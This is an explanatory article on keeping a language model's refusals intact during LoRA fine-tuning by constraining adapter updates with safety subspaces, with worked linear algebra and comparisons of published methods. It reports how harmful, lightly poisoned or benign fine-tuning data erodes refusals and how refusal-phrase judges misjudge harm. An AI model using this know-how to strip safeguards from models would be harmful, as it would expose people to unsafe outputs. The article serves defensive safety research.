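# Constraining low-rank adapter updates with a safety subspace during fine-tuning

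## Adapters, safety training and what fine-tuning undoes

Constraining adapter updates with a safety subspace is a way to fine-tune a language model without weakening its refusals of harmful requests. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, usually for one job. Many people start from a chat model whose developer has already trained it to refuse such requests, and train a low-rank adapter, an add-on that costs far less to train than the model. The constraint methods select directions in the model's weights that are thought to relate to safety, and limit how the adapter can move the weights relative to those directions.

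Fine-tuning can make a chat model less safe even when the training data is harmless. In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older open chat model from Meta, on Alpaca, a collection of about 52,000 everyday instructions with answers, none of them harmful. They gave the model harmful requests from the standard AdvBench list before and after fine-tuning, and a moderation model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The unsafe share rose from 0.0% to 23.7% after one pass through Alpaca. It rose from 1.4% to 11.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a later Meta model, and from 47.8% to 82.5% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose refusals were already weak.

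### How a low-rank adapter works

A language model is largely a stack of weight matrices, each of which turns an input vector $x$ into an output $Wx$. Full fine-tuning adjusts every entry of every $W$. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA* (short for low-rank adaptation), froze $W$ and added a second matrix beside it, the adapter update $\Delta W$, as a product of two thin matrices:

$$h = Wx + \Delta W x = Wx + BAx$$

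If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is small. Training changes only $B$ and $A$.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together have $8 \times (4096 + 4096) = 65{,}536$, or one for every 256 in the full matrix. $A$ starts out random and $B$ starts at zero, so $\Delta W$ is zero at the first step and the model starts out unchanged. After training, the user can add $BA$ to $W$ and run the result with no extra computation. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the change a model needs for a new task has a low "intrinsic rank", and on GPT-3 they found that a rank of one or two could be enough.

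An adapter with few trainable parameters can still change the weights substantially, because $BA$ is a full 4096 by 4096 matrix and every entry can be nonzero. The low rank limits the directions the update's output can take, since $\Delta W x$ is a combination of the $r$ columns of $B$ for every input $x$. A lower rank does not reliably protect refusals. In the SaLoRA experiments, doubling the rank from 16 to 32 raised the share of unsafe responses to 31.7% for Llama-2-7B-Chat but lowered it to 8.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

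### The base model, the aligned model and the difference between them

Developers of open models often release two checkpoints. The base model comes out of pretraining and predicts the next token of text. The aligned model is the chat or instruct version that the developer makes from it, by training on example conversations and on human preferences between answers. Anyone who has both can subtract one from the other, separately for each weight matrix:

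$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

This is the alignment difference. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, built a defence on it, and the attraction is plain enough: $V$ costs two downloads and a subtraction, with no harmful prompts to collect and no extra training. (It also requires the developer to have published the base model, which not all do.)

But $V$ reflects all the training between the two checkpoints, which taught the model to take turns in a conversation, follow instructions, lay out answers and keep a polite tone, as well as to refuse. Hsu and colleagues themselves describe $V$ as the product of both instruction tuning and safety training. The claim that some part of $V$ represents safety is therefore an assumption.

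They did try one relevant variation. Instead of the base model, they subtracted an aligned model whose refusals they had removed by fine-tuning on a few harmful samples, which should leave much less chat training in the difference. The defence gave almost the same harmfulness scores. This suggests the method is robust, but it is weaker evidence about what $V$ contains, because the same result would follow if discarding most of a harmful update helps regardless of which directions are kept.

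### The linear algebra the methods need

Two vectors are orthogonal when their dot product is zero. The vectors $(3, 4)$ and $(4, -3)$ are orthogonal because their dot product is $12 - 12 = 0$, so movement along one involves no movement along the other. A subspace is the set of all vectors you can make by scaling and adding a few chosen vectors. The floor of a room is a two-dimensional subspace of three-dimensional space.

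A projector is a matrix $P$ that keeps the part of a vector lying in some subspace and removes the rest. For example, the direction $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ has length 1, so $P = uu^\top$ projects onto it. Applied to $(5, 0)$, this $P$ gives $(1.8, 2.4)$ and removes $(3.2, -2.4)$. The two pieces are orthogonal and add up to the original vector. Projecting a second time changes nothing, so $P^2 = P$. For a subspace with several directions, $u$ is replaced by a matrix $U$ whose columns are mutually orthogonal unit vectors spanning the subspace. Then $UU^\top$ keeps the component inside the subspace, and $I - UU^\top$ keeps the component outside it.

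Projectors suit adapters well because the projected update, $P\Delta W = P(BA) = (PB)A$, is still a product of two thin matrices and therefore an adapter.

Singular value decomposition finds the main directions of a matrix. It writes any matrix $M$ as a sum

$$M = \sigma_1 u_1 q_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 q_2^\top + \dots$$

in which each term measures how far the input points along $q_i$, multiplies by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and sends the result out along $u_i$. The $u_i$ are orthogonal to one another, so are the $q_i$, and the largest singular value comes first. The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of a matrix: square all the entries, add them up, take the root. A diagonal matrix with entries 12 and 5 has those two numbers as its singular values and a Frobenius norm of $\sqrt{144 + 25} = 13$. Keeping only its first direction keeps 144/169 of the squared norm, about 85%.

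The decomposition matters because the columns of a full-rank square $V$ span the entire output space, so the projector onto that span is the identity matrix and constrains nothing. To constrain updates, the alignment subspace must be the span of only $V$'s main directions, and someone has to choose how many to keep.

In very high dimensions, almost all pairs of vectors are nearly orthogonal. Two random 4096 by 4096 matrices, flattened into vectors, typically have a cosine (the dot product divided by both lengths) of around 1/4096 in size. A near-zero cosine between two weight changes is therefore expected by default and is not, on its own, evidence of anything special about either.

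### Harmless, lightly poisoned and purely harmful data

Experimenters test defences on three kinds of fine-tuning data. The harshest contains only harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 such pairs and used GPT-4 to grade its answers to test requests. The share of answers given the most harmful grade rose from 0.3% to 80.0% with full fine-tuning and to 80.6% with LoRA. With only ten pairs, full fine-tuning raised it to 50.0%.

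Lightly poisoned data contain a few harmful examples mixed into an ordinary task, and the poison ratio $p$ is the harmful share of the total. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 examples at several ratios. With clean data, a moderation model judged 2.4% of the fine-tuned model's answers to harmful requests unsafe. That share rose to 16.4% at $p = 0.05$ and 46.8% at $p = 0.2$. Accuracy on the ordinary task stayed between 81.0% and 84.3% throughout, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

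Qi and colleagues gave the first broad evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals. On Alpaca, full fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 16.1%, and LoRA raised it to 25.2%. The LoRA run used batches of 16 examples and the full run used batches of 128, so this difference doesn't show that LoRA is more dangerous. Full fine-tuning with batches of 16 gave 23.6%, and also raising the learning rate gave 46.4%.

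More recent measurements support the opposite conclusion. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, which raised its attack success rate, as judged by GPT-4o mini, from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, the rate was 2.4% after the same 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000. Some of LoRA's early advantage may arise because the shorter run, about twenty update steps by their settings, barely changes an adapter that starts at zero. The effect also depends on the model. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose only from 7.3% to 9.1% after 5,000 examples with LoRA, which leaves a defence very little to repair.

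The kind of harmless data also matters. Li and colleagues found that training on commonsense questions took Llama-2-7B-Chat to 7.8%, compared with 23.7% for Alpaca at the same rank. But narrow tasks can also substantially reduce safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports such a loss in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, though the loss was smaller than after training on harmful data.

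Screening the data does not solve this. Toxicity detectors can catch openly harmful examples, but *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that the harmless ones that weaken safety tend to pass. Guo and colleagues tried a more selective filter, choosing the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data. Full fine-tuning on these examples still produced an attack success rate of 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 chosen at random.

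The safety behavior that fine-tuning removes seems to be shallow. After fine-tuning on 100 examples had broken the refusals, Guo and colleagues brought the attack success rate back to 0% with ten safety examples. In one of their models, just starting each answer with a refusal phrase cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. A model that could no longer identify harmful requests would be unlikely to recover so easily. The fine-tuned model probably still identifies them but no longer refuses them.

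### Measuring harm and usefulness

All these percentages depend on how the answers are judged. The crudest method searches each answer for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Qi and colleagues show that this method can err in both directions. It passed smuggling instructions as safe because they contained the word "illegal", and it flagged an answer that had turned a request to promote gambling into advice on gambling responsibly. Their GPT-4 judge instead reads the request and answer together and grades the harm from 1 to 5. When deciding only whether an answer was harmful, it agreed well with human raters (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). Moderation models such as Llama Guard also read the content and cost less to run.

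The scoring method can greatly change how safe a model appears. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, then scored its answers by checking for refusal phrases and by having GPT-4 grade their harmfulness. By the first method, 86.7% of attacks succeeded. GPT-4's grades averaged 2.25 out of 5, so at most 31% of the answers can have received the top grade. Most of the answers counted as successful attacks therefore lacked a refusal phrase but were not graded as maximally harmful.

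Share of harmful requests counted as successful attacks, in per cent, before and after LoRA fine-tuning on Alpaca data:

| Source | Model | Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0.0 | 23.7 |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-4, top grade only | 0.3 | 25.2 |
| Hsu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | refusal phrases | 3.0 | 86.7 |
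| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPT-4o mini | 6.2 | 44.8 |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPT-4o mini | 7.3 | 9.1 |

The test requests and training settings also differ between these papers, so a defence's score is meaningful only when compared with the undefended score from the same paper. In their survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting both a phrase-based rate and a content-based one.

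Papers report utility as well as harm, because a defence that shrank $\Delta W$ to zero would preserve every refusal but teach the model nothing. Utility can mean success at the new task, measured by accuracy for classification or by word overlap with a reference text for summaries. It can also mean general ability, for which Hsu and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions that GPT-4 grades out of 10. The two do not always improve together. Training on dialogue summaries raised the overlap score of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 34% to about 50%, while training on Alpaca lowered the same model's MT-Bench score from 6.31 to 5.06.

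### During training or afterwards

If filtering the data is not enough, the remaining option is to constrain the update itself, either during training or afterward. Hsu and colleagues let the adapter train freely and then projected its update once, in selected layers, with a matrix built from $V$. Post-hoc projection needs no access to the training run, so it works even on an adapter that someone else made. But $B$ and $A$ were trained without the projection, and the procedure doesn't readjust the rest of the update to make up for what the projection removes. Yang and colleagues also object that projecting layers piecemeal can disrupt features that the layers have learned to share.

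The alternative is to apply the restriction at every training step. A soft penalty adds a loss term that penalizes forbidden updates, while a hard constraint limits the adapter's structure so that they cannot occur. With either method, the optimizer can look for a way to do the task among the updates that the rule favours or allows. However, someone must fix the rule before training starts. The model learns the task less well if the rule excludes directions the task needs, and its refusals still weaken if the rule protects the wrong directions.

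## The alignment subspace and two opposite ways of constraining an update with it

Researchers use the word "orthogonal" for two opposite rules about safety subspaces, which makes the rules easy to confuse. In AsFT, Yang and colleagues penalize the part of an adapter update that is orthogonal to the alignment difference $V$. In SaLoRA, Li and colleagues instead require orthogonality, by making the adapter's output orthogonal to features that the model computes on harmful prompts.

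### Inside and outside constraints

A projector $P$ onto a subspace of a layer's output space can constrain an update $\Delta W$ in two opposite ways. An inside constraint keeps the update within the subspace, so that $P\Delta W = \Delta W$. An outside constraint keeps the update out of it, so that $P\Delta W = 0$. Only a zero update satisfies both. For example, if the subspace is spanned by $(1, 0, 0)$ and one column of the update is $(1, 2, 2)$, the inside constraint leaves $(1, 0, 0)$ and the outside constraint leaves $(0, 2, 2)$.

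An inside constraint assumes that movement along $V$ is safe. Alignment training moved the weights from the base model to the aligned model along $V$, so further movement in the same directions should not undo the alignment. Hsu and colleagues expect that projecting an adapter onto $V$ finds updates that do the task and stay safe. Yang and colleagues found that the models they tested tolerated much larger movement along $V$ than along the direction of harmful fine-tuning.

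But a subspace that contains $V$ also contains $-V$, so an inside constraint permits adding $-V$ to the aligned weights, which undoes alignment training and gives back the base model. A rank-8 adapter could not reproduce all of $-V$, but it could subtract the eight largest directions. These methods therefore assume that the fine-tuning data won't move the weights back toward the base model, an assumption that seems safer for a harmless task than for a poisoned one.

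A constraint that keeps the update outside the safety subspace instead assumes that some directions carry the model's safety behavior and that movement in them overwrites it. Li and colleagues find those directions in activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer, because they attribute lost refusals to changed features on harmful prompts. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) finds them in gradients on safety data and treats safety as an earlier task that later training must not disturb. *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced an older method of this kind, O-LoRA, which was designed to stop a model forgetting old tasks, not to preserve safety. It keeps each new adapter orthogonal to the previous ones. All of these methods also make an equally strong assumption, that the unprotected directions are harmless.

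The two premises need not conflict, since the subspaces have different sources and a direction can lie in the span of $V$ without being a protected one. For a single subspace, though, if alignment training produced refusals by moving the weights along $V$, one could argue either for keeping new updates inside $V$ or for keeping them out of it. Yang and colleagues tried both with the same $V$. The harmful score, judged by a moderation model, fell as they increased the penalty on movement away from $V$, but stayed high when they penalized movement along $V$. This favors the inside rule, unless one penalty shrank the update much more than the other.

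### Three meanings of orthogonality

A weight change is a matrix, and a matrix can be orthogonal to something in at least three senses.

Whole-matrix orthogonality treats each matrix as one long vector. The update is orthogonal to $V$ if the products of matching entries add up to zero:

$$\langle \Delta W, V\rangle_F = \sum_{i,j} \Delta W_{ij} V_{ij} = 0$$

For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, this is a single equation on 16,777,216 entries, so it removes only one degree of freedom from the update.

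Output-side orthogonality means $U^\top \Delta W = 0$, where the columns of $U$ are the protected output directions. The adapter's output $\Delta W x$ therefore has no component along these directions for any input $x$. Each protected direction removes 4,096 degrees of freedom, so 32 directions remove 131,072, or 1/128 of the total.

Input-side orthogonality means $\Delta W X = 0$, where the columns of $X$ are chosen inputs to the layer, usually activations recorded on harmful prompts. The adapter adds nothing to the layer's output on those inputs, and its effect on inputs orthogonal to them is unconstrained. Here the projector multiplies the update from the right, as $\Delta W P$.

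SaLoRA constrains the update on the output side of a layer. GuardSpace (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*) and the weight constraint in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) constrain it on the input side. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) groups SaLoRA and GuardSpace together as methods that project updates into null spaces derived from activations, but their guarantees differ. An output-side constraint stops the update from changing the layer's output in certain directions on every input, including harmless ones, but the update can still change the output for a harmful prompt in the remaining directions. An input-side constraint keeps the layer's entire output unchanged on the chosen inputs, but gives no protection for a harmful request whose activations fall outside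 the span of those inputs' activations.

The difference between the whole-matrix and output-side senses is easy to miss, and a small example shows how far apart they can be. Let $V$ be the diagonal matrix with entries 3, 1 and 0.01, and let $\Delta W$ be diagonal with entries 1, −3 and 0. Then

$$\langle \Delta W, V \rangle_F = 3 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot (-3) + 0.01 \cdot 0 = 0$$

so the update is orthogonal to $V$ as a whole matrix. Yet all of its output lies along the first two coordinates, which are the two main output directions of $V$. By the output-side test it is completely inside.

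Both of the inside methods described so far switch from one sense to the other. Hsu and colleagues introduce $V$ as a vector in the space of all weight matrices, with the Frobenius inner product, but then project with a matrix that acts on the output side. Yang and colleagues support their rule with whole-matrix cosines between $V$ and the changes that harmful fine-tuning makes, but then write the penalty with an output-side projector. The cosines are close to zero, but they don't determine how much of a harmful update falls outside the output directions of $V$. In the example, the cosine is zero even though the update lies entirely within those directions.

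Taken literally, a whole-matrix inside constraint would not work for an adapter, because it would require $\Delta W$ to be a multiple of $V$. A rank-8 matrix cannot equal a nonzero multiple of a matrix whose rank is in the thousands.

O-LoRA constrains the output side of the update, but a reader who knows only the common notation, $\Delta W = BA$, would think it constrains the input side. Wang and colleagues write the update as $AB$, where $A$ has $d$ rows, and penalize $A_i^\top A_t$ for an old task $i$ and a new task $t$. In the common notation, that penalty is on $B_i^\top B_t$, which is how *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) restates it.

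Gradient-based methods also differ in the space where they define the protected directions. Guo, Wu and Yiu combine the entries of $B$ and $A$ into one vector and compute its empirical Fisher information matrix, an average of outer products of gradients. The leading eigenvectors are the directions in which a small parameter change most alters the probability of the safe answers. These directions lie in the space of adapter parameters, not on either side of $\Delta W$. Averaging over 500 examples gives at most 500 protected directions, while a rank-16 adapter for a 4096 by 4096 matrix has 131,072 parameters. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) also starts from Fisher information but uses it to build a projector $P_A$ that multiplies the update from the left, splitting it into an alignment-sensitive part, $P_A\Delta W$, and a part left for the task, $(I - P_A)\Delta W$.

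Whole-matrix orthogonality restricts an update seriously when a method imposes it many times, as Kim and colleagues do in WSR-Tune. They rewrite each weight matrix in a basis taken from activations on harmful prompts and refusals, then freeze the coefficients to which the loss on safety data is most sensitive. Freezing one coefficient keeps the update orthogonal to one rank-one matrix, so freezing a tenth of them in a 4096 by 4096 matrix imposes about 1.7 million such constraints. Their results suggest that when a constraint keeps an update out of certain directions, the choice of directions can matter more than their number. They fine-tuned a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B and averaged a harmfulness measure over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around refusals). The average was 53.8 with nothing frozen, 18.4 with half of the original weights frozen, and 14.7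 with only a tenth of the coefficients in the new basis frozen.

### The exact projector and its cheap substitute

To project onto the columns of $V$, Hsu and colleagues start from the textbook formula, which Yang and colleagues also use:

$$\hat{C} = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

Reading from the right, $V^\top$ measures how far the update lines up with each column of $V$, the inverse corrects for the columns' lengths and overlaps, and $V$ combines the columns using the corrected values. Squaring $\hat{C}$ puts $V^\top V$ next to its inverse, and the two cancel, so $\hat{C}^2 = \hat{C}$ and $\hat{C}$ is a true projector.

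The inverse is slow. Hsu and colleagues measured 2.17 seconds for $\hat{C}$ and 0.0086 seconds for a substitute that drops it:

$$C = \frac{VV^\top}{\|V\|_F}$$

We can apply each version to the column $(1, 2, 2)$, using the same diagonal $V$ with entries 3, 1 and 0.01. For the exact projector, $V^\top V$ has diagonal entries 9, 1 and 0.0001, and its inverse has 1/9, 1 and 10,000. Multiplying out gives 1, 1 and 1, so the exact projector is the identity matrix and removes nothing, even though the third direction of $V$ is 300 times weaker than the first.

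Keeping only the top direction of $V$ gives a different projector, with diagonal entries 1, 0 and 0. It turns the column into $(1, 0, 0)$.

For the substitute, the Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{9 + 1 + 0.0001} \approx 3.162$, so $C$ has diagonal entries of about 2.846, 0.316 and 0.00003. $C$ turns the column into about $(2.85, 0.63, 0)$. Applying $C$ again increases the first entry further, whereas applying a projector a second time would change nothing.

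| Matrix applied | Applied once to (1, 2, 2) | Applied twice |
|---|---|---|
| Exact projector | (1, 2, 2) | (1, 2, 2) |
| Projector onto the top direction only | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Substitute | (2.85, 0.63, 0.00) | (8.10, 0.20, 0.00) |

The substitute multiplies the update's component along the $i$-th direction of $V$ by $\sigma_i^2 / \|V\|_F$, where $\sigma_i$ is the singular value, so a direction a third as strong gets a ninth of the weight. The result also depends on the scale of $V$. If every entry of $V$ were ten times smaller, its columns would span the same space, but the substitute would return about $(0.285, 0.063, 0)$. The formula resembles the projector onto a single vector $v$, $vv^\top/\|v\|^2$, but does not square the norm.

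This dependence on size could matter in practice. The weights add up to exactly $\|V\|_F$. If the entries of a 4096 by 4096 alignment difference are typically around 0.0005 in size, the norm is about 2. That total is spread over 4,096 weights, so the substitute multiplies most directions by a number very close to zero. Applied to every layer, it would nearly erase the adapter and return the aligned model. Hsu and colleagues' result for Llama-2-7B-Chat is consistent with this. They fine-tuned the model on purely harmful data and applied the substitute to all adapted layers. GPT-4 then gave the model's answers a mean harmfulness score of 1.055 out of 5, compared with 1.058 before fine-tuning. The model's MT-Bench score was 6.34, compared with 6.31 before. Deleting the adapter would produce similar scores, so they don't show whether the projection kept safe learning and discarded the rest.

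### Why a full-rank difference leaves nothing to remove

As noted earlier, the exact projector is the identity for any square, full-rank $V$. The reason is that such a $V$ has an inverse:

$$V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top = V V^{-1} (V^\top)^{-1} V^\top = I$$

An outside constraint built on this projector would allow no update at all.

Real alignment differences come close to this case. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) reports the ranks of instruct-minus-base differences for two models, and most of the differences were full rank or nearly so. In gemma-2b-it, the differences for the query matrices (part of the attention weights) fell short of the maximum rank of 2,048 by 2 to 9, so the exact projector would keep at least 99.5% of the output directions. In mistral-7b-it, they fell short of the maximum of 4,096 by 28 to 1,788, so at least one difference left a sizeable space outside its span.

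The effect of the exact projector also depends on the matrix's shape. A matrix with more rows than columns, such as the 11,008 by 4,096 matrices in the feed-forward layers of Llama-2-7B, cannot span its whole output space, so the projector does remove part of the update. If a matrix has fewer rows than columns, like the 1,024 by 4,096 value matrices in the attention layers of Llama-3-8B, $V^\top V$ has no inverse and the formula is undefined.

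One of Hsu and colleagues' results seems to conflict with the algebra. They tested both the exact projector and the substitute on Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on harmful data. The adapted matrices there are square, so with a full-rank $V$ the exact projector would have left the harmfulness at its undefended value of 4.66, but they report 1.18 for it. Either the weight differences were far from full rank or the computer did not produce the true projector. The second is quite possible, because forming $V^\top V$ squares the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values, which raises it from 300 to 90,000 in the toy matrix. Since 32-bit arithmetic carries about seven significant digits, the inverse is unreliable in the weakest directions once the original ratio reaches a few thousand. The calculation would then distort or drop those directions even if no one had chosen a cutoff.

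AsFT has the same difficulty. If $V$ is square and full-rank, the penalized part $(I - \hat{C})\Delta W$ is zero for every update, so the penalty does nothing. If $V$ is instead flattened into a single vector, the penalty applies to nearly the whole update, since the harmful updates that Yang and colleagues measured had cosines with $V$ of only about 0.0006. It would then be close to a plain penalty on the size of the update. Their penalty clearly had an effect, so they cannot have used the exact projector for a square, full-rank matrix.

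Input-side methods have a similar problem. GuardSpace keeps only the directions in which the recorded activations have no component at all. Zhang and colleagues record activations for every token of 520 prompts, and even eight tokens per prompt would give 4,160 vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Unless many of these vectors are linearly dependent, no direction is left over, and the method needs a cutoff below which components count as zero. Kim and colleagues found that activations on harmful prompts have a clear low-rank pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat, so a cutoff should keep the layer's outputs on those prompts almost, but not exactly, fixed. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* largely avoids the problem by recording one vector per prompt, because the space probably has more dimensions than there are prompts.

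### Choosing how many directions to keep

When $V$ is square and full-rank, the restriction therefore comes from the truncation or the substitute's weights, not from the span of $V$. Truncating explicitly is cleaner. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) take the top $k$ output directions of $V$ as the columns of $U_k$ and use $P_k = U_kU_k^\top$. They test $k$ from 1% to 99% of the maximum rank. They apply both rules with the same projector, calling the inside rule "parallel" and the outside rule "orthogonal".

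*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps enough directions to account for 95% of the squared norm of $V$. In the toy example, the top direction accounts for about 90%, so a 95% cutoff keeps two directions and turns the column $(1, 2, 2)$ into $(1, 2, 0)$. Keeping two directions preserves 56% of the column's squared norm, while keeping one preserves 11%, so a small change in the cutoff can make a large difference to the update.

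A sharp drop in the singular values of $V$ would suggest a cutoff, but the evidence on whether one exists is indirect. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) examines the difference between two checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning. The ten largest singular values of each matrix held only 10% to 19% of the squared norm, and the top fifth of the directions held less than 80%. The difference between a base and an aligned model may not be spread out in this way, but if it is, a 95% cutoff keeps a large part of the space.

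Finding that a few directions dominate also would not show that they came from alignment training, let alone from safety training. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) uses stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the largest squared singular value, which is low when a few directions dominate. On a normalized scale, random noise scored 0.336 and a real fine-tuning update scored 0.080, but the difference between two unrelated models scored about the same as the update, at 0.077.

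Truncation also determines how much of the update survives, regardless of what the directions represent. A subspace with $k$ of $d$ dimensions contains, on average, $k/d$ of the squared norm of an unrelated vector. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the share of an update inside the subspace rose linearly with $k$ for both helpful and harmful fine-tuning, and that random subspaces gave the same line. If the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, an inside projection removes about 99% of the update's squared norm, while an outside projection removes about 1%.

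The two rules differ greatly in how strongly they constrain the update, as well as in direction. Shrinking the adapter could restore refusals by itself, so the natural control for an inside projection after training is a projection onto a random subspace of the same dimension. This comparison is harder to interpret when the constraint is applied during training, because the optimizer can make the update grow again in the directions that are still allowed.

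CSULoRA softens the truncation. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues project on both sides, with $P_L$ from the main output directions of $V$ and $P_R$ from its main input directions. This cuts a trained update into four blocks: inside both subspaces, inside only one of them (two blocks), and outside both. The block inside both, $P_L\Delta W P_R$, stays as it is. Each other block $b$ shrinks by the factor

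$$\gamma_b = \frac{1}{1 + E_b / (E_{\text{in}} + 0.05\,E)}$$

where $E_b$ is the block's squared norm, $E_{\text{in}}$ is that of the block inside both, and $E$ is that of the whole update. If all four blocks are equal, the other three keep 55% of their size. If the inside block holds only 1% of the squared norm and the block outside both holds 90%, the outside block keeps about 6%. An update that mostly avoids the alignment subspace therefore shrinks almost as much as under a hard projection.

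### The methods side by side

In the table below, "hard" and "soft" describe constraints that act throughout training unless the entry gives a different time.

| Method | Subspace taken from | Rule | Side of the matrix | Soft or hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA, Hsu and colleagues | $V$, through the substitute | inside | output | reweighting, once after training |
| CSULoRA, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues | main directions of $V$ | inside | both | soft, once after training |
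| AsFT, Yang and colleagues | $V$ | inside | output | soft |
| SaLoRA, Li and colleagues | layer outputs on harmful prompts and safe answers | outside | output | hard |
| GuardSpace, Zhang and colleagues | layer inputs on harmful prompts | outside | input | hard |
| Weight constraint in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* | layer inputs on harmful prompts | outside | input | hard |
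| *AlignGuard-LoRA* | gradients (Fisher information) | outside | output | soft |
| SafeAnchor, Guo, Wu and Yiu | gradients on safety data (Fisher information) | outside | neither; entries of $B$ and $A$ | hard, relaxed where safety matters less |
| WSR-Tune, Kim and colleagues | activations and gradients on safety data | outside | single coefficients | hard |
| O-LoRA, Wang and colleagues | adapters from earlier tasks | outside | output | soft |

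## Penalising movement away from the alignment direction

AsFT applies the inside rule as a soft penalty during training. Yang and colleagues, who posted the method in June 2025, call the alignment difference $V$ the "alignment direction" and add a loss term that penalises adapter updates in other directions. The method needs no safety data, only the aligned and base checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues later treated it as the state-of-the-art baseline.

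### The loss and what a training step does

For each adapted weight matrix, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\|(I - C)\Delta W\|_F^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss on the fine-tuning data, $C$ is the projector built from $V$, and $\lambda$ sets the price of movement outside. Yang and colleagues describe this as a constrained problem, but a penalty with a fixed $\lambda$ is a relaxed version of one. The adapter can still move outside if the task gains enough from it.

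The paper writes $I - C$ as $C_{\text{harm}}^{\perp}$ and calls the corresponding direction $d_{\text{harm}}^{\perp}$. This notation is easy to misread, because it would normally refer to whatever is orthogonal to the harmful direction, which is where one would want updates to stay. AsFT uses it for whatever is orthogonal to the alignment direction, which is where the penalty applies, so "the complement of $V$" is a clearer name.

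To see how the penalty acts, write $Q = I - C$. Because $Q$ is an orthogonal projector, $Q^\top Q = Q$, and the penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ is

$$R = \|QBA\|_F^2 = \operatorname{tr}(A^\top B^\top Q B A)$$

A small change $\delta B$ alters $R$ by $2\operatorname{tr}(A^\top B^\top Q\,\delta B\,A)$, so the gradient of $R$ with respect to $B$ is $2QBAA^\top$. If $G$ is the gradient of the task loss with respect to the full weight matrix, the task contributes $GA^\top$, and together

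$$\nabla_B \mathcal{L} = GA^\top + 2\lambda\,(I - C)BAA^\top$$

A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ then treats the two parts of $B$ differently:

$$CB \;\leftarrow\; CB - \eta\,CGA^\top$$

$$(I-C)B \;\leftarrow\; (I-C)B\,(I - 2\eta\lambda AA^\top) - \eta\,(I-C)GA^\top$$

The part of $B$ inside the subspace is updated as in ordinary LoRA training. The part outside also gets its usual update from the task loss, but the penalty shrinks it toward zero at each step, faster where $A$ is large. The penalty has no effect on the first step because $B$ starts at zero.

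The penalty also shrinks $A$, which contributes to both parts of the update, so it somewhat restricts movement inside the subspace too. Yang and colleagues used the AdamW optimizer, which rescales each gradient entry, so their actual update steps differ from those given by these formulas.

As a one-dimensional example, suppose the task loss for an outside coordinate $x$ is $(x-1)^2$, which is smallest at $x = 1$. Adding the penalty $\lambda x^2$ moves the minimum to $1/(1+\lambda)$, which is 0.91 for $\lambda = 0.1$, 0.5 for $\lambda = 1$ and 0.09 for $\lambda = 10$. If the task loss were multiplied by 100, the minimum would be at 0.99 even with $\lambda = 1$. The penalty therefore resists weak pressure from the data much better than strong pressure, and it gives no guarantee against heavily poisoned data.

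### The narrow safety basin

The argument for the penalty builds on experiments with random changes to the weights. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the weights of four open chat models, gave them 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, and checked the answers for refusal phrases. The models kept refusing when the noise was small, but abruptly stopped as it increased. They called the region where the models kept refusing the "safety basin". They scaled the noise in each layer to that layer's norm, so a distance of 0.1 means changing every layer by 10% of its norm.

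Yang and colleagues used the same test to compare two chosen directions, $V$ itself and the weight change produced by fine-tuning on harmful data. They measured how far each model could move along each direction before it failed a safety threshold.

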